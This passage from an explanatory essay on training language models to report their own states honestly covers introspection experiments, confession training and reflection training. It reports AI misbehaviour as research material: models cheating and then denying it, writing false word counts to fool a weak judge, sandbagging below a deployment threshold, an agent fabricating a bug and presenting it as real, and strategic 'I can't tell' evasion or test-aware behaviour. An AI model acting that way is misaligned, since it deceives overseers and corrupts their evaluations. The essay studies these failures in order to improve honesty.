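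Llama-3.1-8B, trained to make the same predictions about Qwen3-8B, got 58.1% right. Li and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that a model has privileged access to itself. In another task, models had to describe what kinds of text activate a given direction in Llama-3.1-8B. The older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 out of 100 and Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2, both higher than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. The advantage may therefore come from similar internal representations, which closely related models share, rather than from access that only the model itself has.

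All of these methods need questions with known answers, which are scarce. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues create the answers themselves. They train many copies of a model to have different known behaviors, such as downplaying medical problems, and then train a small add-on that makes the copies describe what they learned.

### Whether a trained report uses the state it describes

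A model can learn to give accurate reports that don't depend on the state they describe. In *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) argue that a stored self-description such as "I am risk-seeking" may fail in unfamiliar situations, because training can't supply one for every context. A report that depends on the state itself could still be accurate in those situations. Singh and colleagues note that the reports of attribute weights could also be stored self-descriptions. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether their models were introspecting.

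Belinda Li of MIT, who led the work on training models to explain their computations, calls a model introspective if it shows "privileged, causal self-consistency". In the essay *Introspective Interpretability*, Li defines self-consistency as a match between the model's descriptions and its behavior or internal mechanisms. The match is causal if changing the behavior changes the description, and vice versa. The model's access to itself is privileged if it explains itself better than another model could with equal resources and the same inputs and outputs.

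Under this definition, teaching a model to say that it ignores users' suggestions should make it ignore them. This suggests that training could also lower H(Y|Z) by making the model's behavior easier to describe, instead of improving its access to its internal state. But if training changes the behavior to match the report, the report would be a poor guide to why the model acted as it did before the training.

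The essay also warns that training a model to explain itself may change its behavior, so that the training answers no longer describe it accurately. This problem may partly correct itself. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of similar models. The explanations often fitted the trained models' own current behavior better than the behavior of the models they were trained to describe. This happened only when the target explanations stayed close enough to the trained model's behavior throughout training.

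It is hard to tell from accuracy alone whether a model's internal state caused its report, because the text and the state usually vary together. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. According to Rubin and colleagues' summary of the results, accurate reports of an internal signal can rely on correlated information instead of the signal itself, and training on interventions reduces this reliance.

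The logarithmic score shows why interventions should help. Suppose a cue in the text agrees with a yes-or-no fact about the state 95% of the time. A model that uses only the cue loses about 0.29 bits per report, so learning to read the state would reduce its loss by at most that much. If the trainers then set the state at random, independently of the text, the cue becomes useless and the best report based on it loses 1 bit. A model that still followed the cue with 95% confidence would lose about 2.2 bits. In injection training, the text never contains a cue to which sentence the researchers chose.

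Researchers can also look inside the model for a shared cause of its behavior and its reports. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on characters' choices but never on reports. They changed only adapters, small sets of weights added to each layer. After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the characters' preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

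Between these two points, information about the preferences had moved to earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that reports become accurate once this information is in layers early enough for the model to put it into words using machinery it already has. They tested the idea on Qwen3-14B, which reported poorly when they trained all 40 of its layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers produced much more accurate reports. A model's access to its preferences can therefore improve because information has moved, even if the model has learned nothing new about them.

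They then built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair made good choices for the same new character, but only one reported its preferences accurately. For each model, they estimated how much every part of the newest adapter contributed to choices and to reports, then compared the two patterns. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others, where 1 would mean identical patterns. To confirm that the patterns reflected causes, they switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

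This is good evidence of a shared cause among accurate reporters as a group, but the scores overlapped too much to certify any individual model. An accurate reporter with a low score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right for reasons unrelated to its choices.

### Rewarding a model for confessing

Most of these experiments concern preferences, hints or injected vectors that researchers can measure. OpenAI has tried to reward honesty more broadly. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training in which a model follows its answer with a confession. The confession lists what a good answer should have achieved, assesses whether the answer achieved it, and notes any uncertainties. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and the model keeps the reward for its answer even if it confesses to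 having earned it by cheating.

Even if a false denial fools the judge half the time, an honest confession earns more on average if the judge accepts it more than half the time. That is likely when the model can point to the line of code where it cheated. For this reason, Barak and colleagues expect honesty to be the easiest way to earn the reward.

One experiment deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting to grade a model on writing sentences with specified numbers of words. The model learned to write false word counts after its sentences, and the judge became worse at spotting violations as training went on. The same judge also graded the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. A judge that can't find an error by itself may be able to verify one that the model points out.

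Confession training works less well when the model doesn't know that it made a mistake. Barak and colleagues report that models failed to confess more often when they had broken an instruction out of confusion than when they had broken it intentionally. A model that believes its miscounted sentence has twelve words can honestly deny the error. In the derivation, rewarding honesty reduces D, but H(Y|Z) stays high if nothing in Z indicates the mistake.

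The judge also works without knowing the true answers, which lets OpenAI use confessions in any training task. The judge can check a claim about cheating against the code. But when a confession describes a hidden motive, the judge may only be able to assess whether the account seems plausible, which encourages confabulation. In one test, the model was told that OpenAI wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. Confessions on this test seemed to get worse with training. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it was trying to stay below the threshold.

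While writing a confession, the model can use attention to read the stored keys and values from its original answer. Barak and colleagues don't yet know how much this helps. They propose comparing a model's confessions about its own transcripts with its confessions about another model's. If the two were equally accurate, rereading the text would be enough to explain the result.

### Training on reflections that the model never writes in use

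Anthropic's counterfactual reflection training aims to make a model more honest by changing what it would say if someone interrupted it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers collected partial transcripts of Claude Haiku 4.5 at work and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote reflections using principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document setting out how its models should behave. The researchers then trained the model to write the same reflections without the principles.

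The researchers tested the model without interrupting it. The model had to write a progress report for each of 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and secretly created one. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real). In 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05.

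Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more active in J-space. Removing 176 related token directions raised the trained model's score on the fabrication test to 0.22, while the original model's score stayed at 0.25. This is evidence that the change in J-space affected what the model wrote. In the role-plays, removing 63 directions reversed only part of the improvement.

However, these tests measure honesty about events in the transcript, such as whether the agent invented a bug. They don't show that the model became better at reporting its internal states. Nobody checked the target reflections against the activations, so the same training could teach a model to write a thoughtful but false account of its own motives.

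### Designing the question and the reply

A report that answers a question needs fewer bits, but it covers only what somebody thought to ask. Barak and colleagues make the same point about confessions, whose rigid structure may miss problems that a chain of thought would reveal. The wording of the question also affects the report. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad asked models about emotion-like states while altering their activations. When the prompt included example answers from the wrong source, the reports shifted toward those examples. Stating which mechanism the question was about reduced the effect.

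Allowing "I can't tell" can more than double the information in a reply, even if the model's access stays the same. Suppose yes and no are equally likely, and Z settles the question half the time and reveals nothing the other half. If the model has to answer yes or no, it is right 75% of the time, and its answer carries 0.19 bits because the reader can't tell which answers are guesses. If it can say "I can't tell" when it doesn't know, the reply carries 0.5 bits, which is all the information Z contains about the answer.

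| What Z supports | Yes or no only | With "I can't tell" | With a stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty half the time, nothing otherwise | 0.19 bits | 0.50 bits | 0.50 bits |
| 90% confidence half the time, 60% otherwise | 0.19 bits | 0.27 bits | 0.28 bits |

In the second row, the model outputs "I can't tell" when its confidence is only 60%. Stating the probability instead preserves slightly more information and lets readers decide how much confidence to require. These advantages depend on the probabilities being accurate, so a grader still has to test them against cases with known answers.

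Checking a model's activations can help interpret an answer of "I can't tell". In one test by Rubin and colleagues, a probe located the altered sentence more than twice as often as the model did. If a model said it couldn't tell in a case where the probe succeeded, the information would be in its activations, but the model wouldn't necessarily be hiding it. Such cases would show where training might give the model more access to this information, as injection training did for the small Llama models.

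Li and colleagues say that people should always validate a model's explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. Developers should also keep some of the probes out of the training reward. A model rewarded for agreeing with a probe may learn to reproduce the probe's mistakes, and the probe would then no longer be an independent check.

### When "I can't tell" becomes an excuse

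A model that is allowed to say "I can't tell" could use the phrase to avoid admitting something it does represent. This would be dishonest, and nobody could detect it from the text alone, because a model that really couldn't tell could give the same reply. A model that gave this reply to every question would never say anything false about the causes of its outputs, but its replies would carry no information.

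A grader who knows the answer can penalize this strategy. In the four-cause example, a model that knows the hint was responsible but gives each cause 25% scores 2 bits worse than if it had reported the truth. In a simpler scheme, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and "I can't tell" earns 0. The model then does best by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident, so a reader can take "I can't tell" to mean that no answer seemed more likely than not. If a wrong answer lost 9 points instead, the model would do best to answer only when it was more than 90% confident, and a reader could infer less from "I can't tell".

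Neither scheme works if the true answer brings some other punishment. If the model also lost 2 points on its original answer for admitting to cheating, it would score higher by claiming not to know. OpenAI's confession training avoids this by not letting the confession affect the reward for the answer. In the results so far, when a model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to admit that it had failed an objective and less likely to say it was unsure whether the misbehavior had occurred.

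Graders can also compare how often a model says "I can't tell" about different topics. If it locates harmless injected concepts but says it can't detect equally detectable signs of cheating, the difference is suspicious even though no single reply is. Researchers can make this comparison using states they have injected or trained into the model, because they know the right answers. But a model that recognizes these tests could answer them honestly and still falsely say "I can't tell" in real use. Li and colleagues also warn that better self-knowledge might help models behave differently during evaluations.

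The schemes are weakest for questions about motives, where the grader usually doesn't know the answer. Developers then have to rely on training with checkable questions to make models honest on uncheckable ones too. Plunkett's results give some reason to expect training to carry over between similar kinds of choice, but the training of Binder's models did not carry over even to related tasks.
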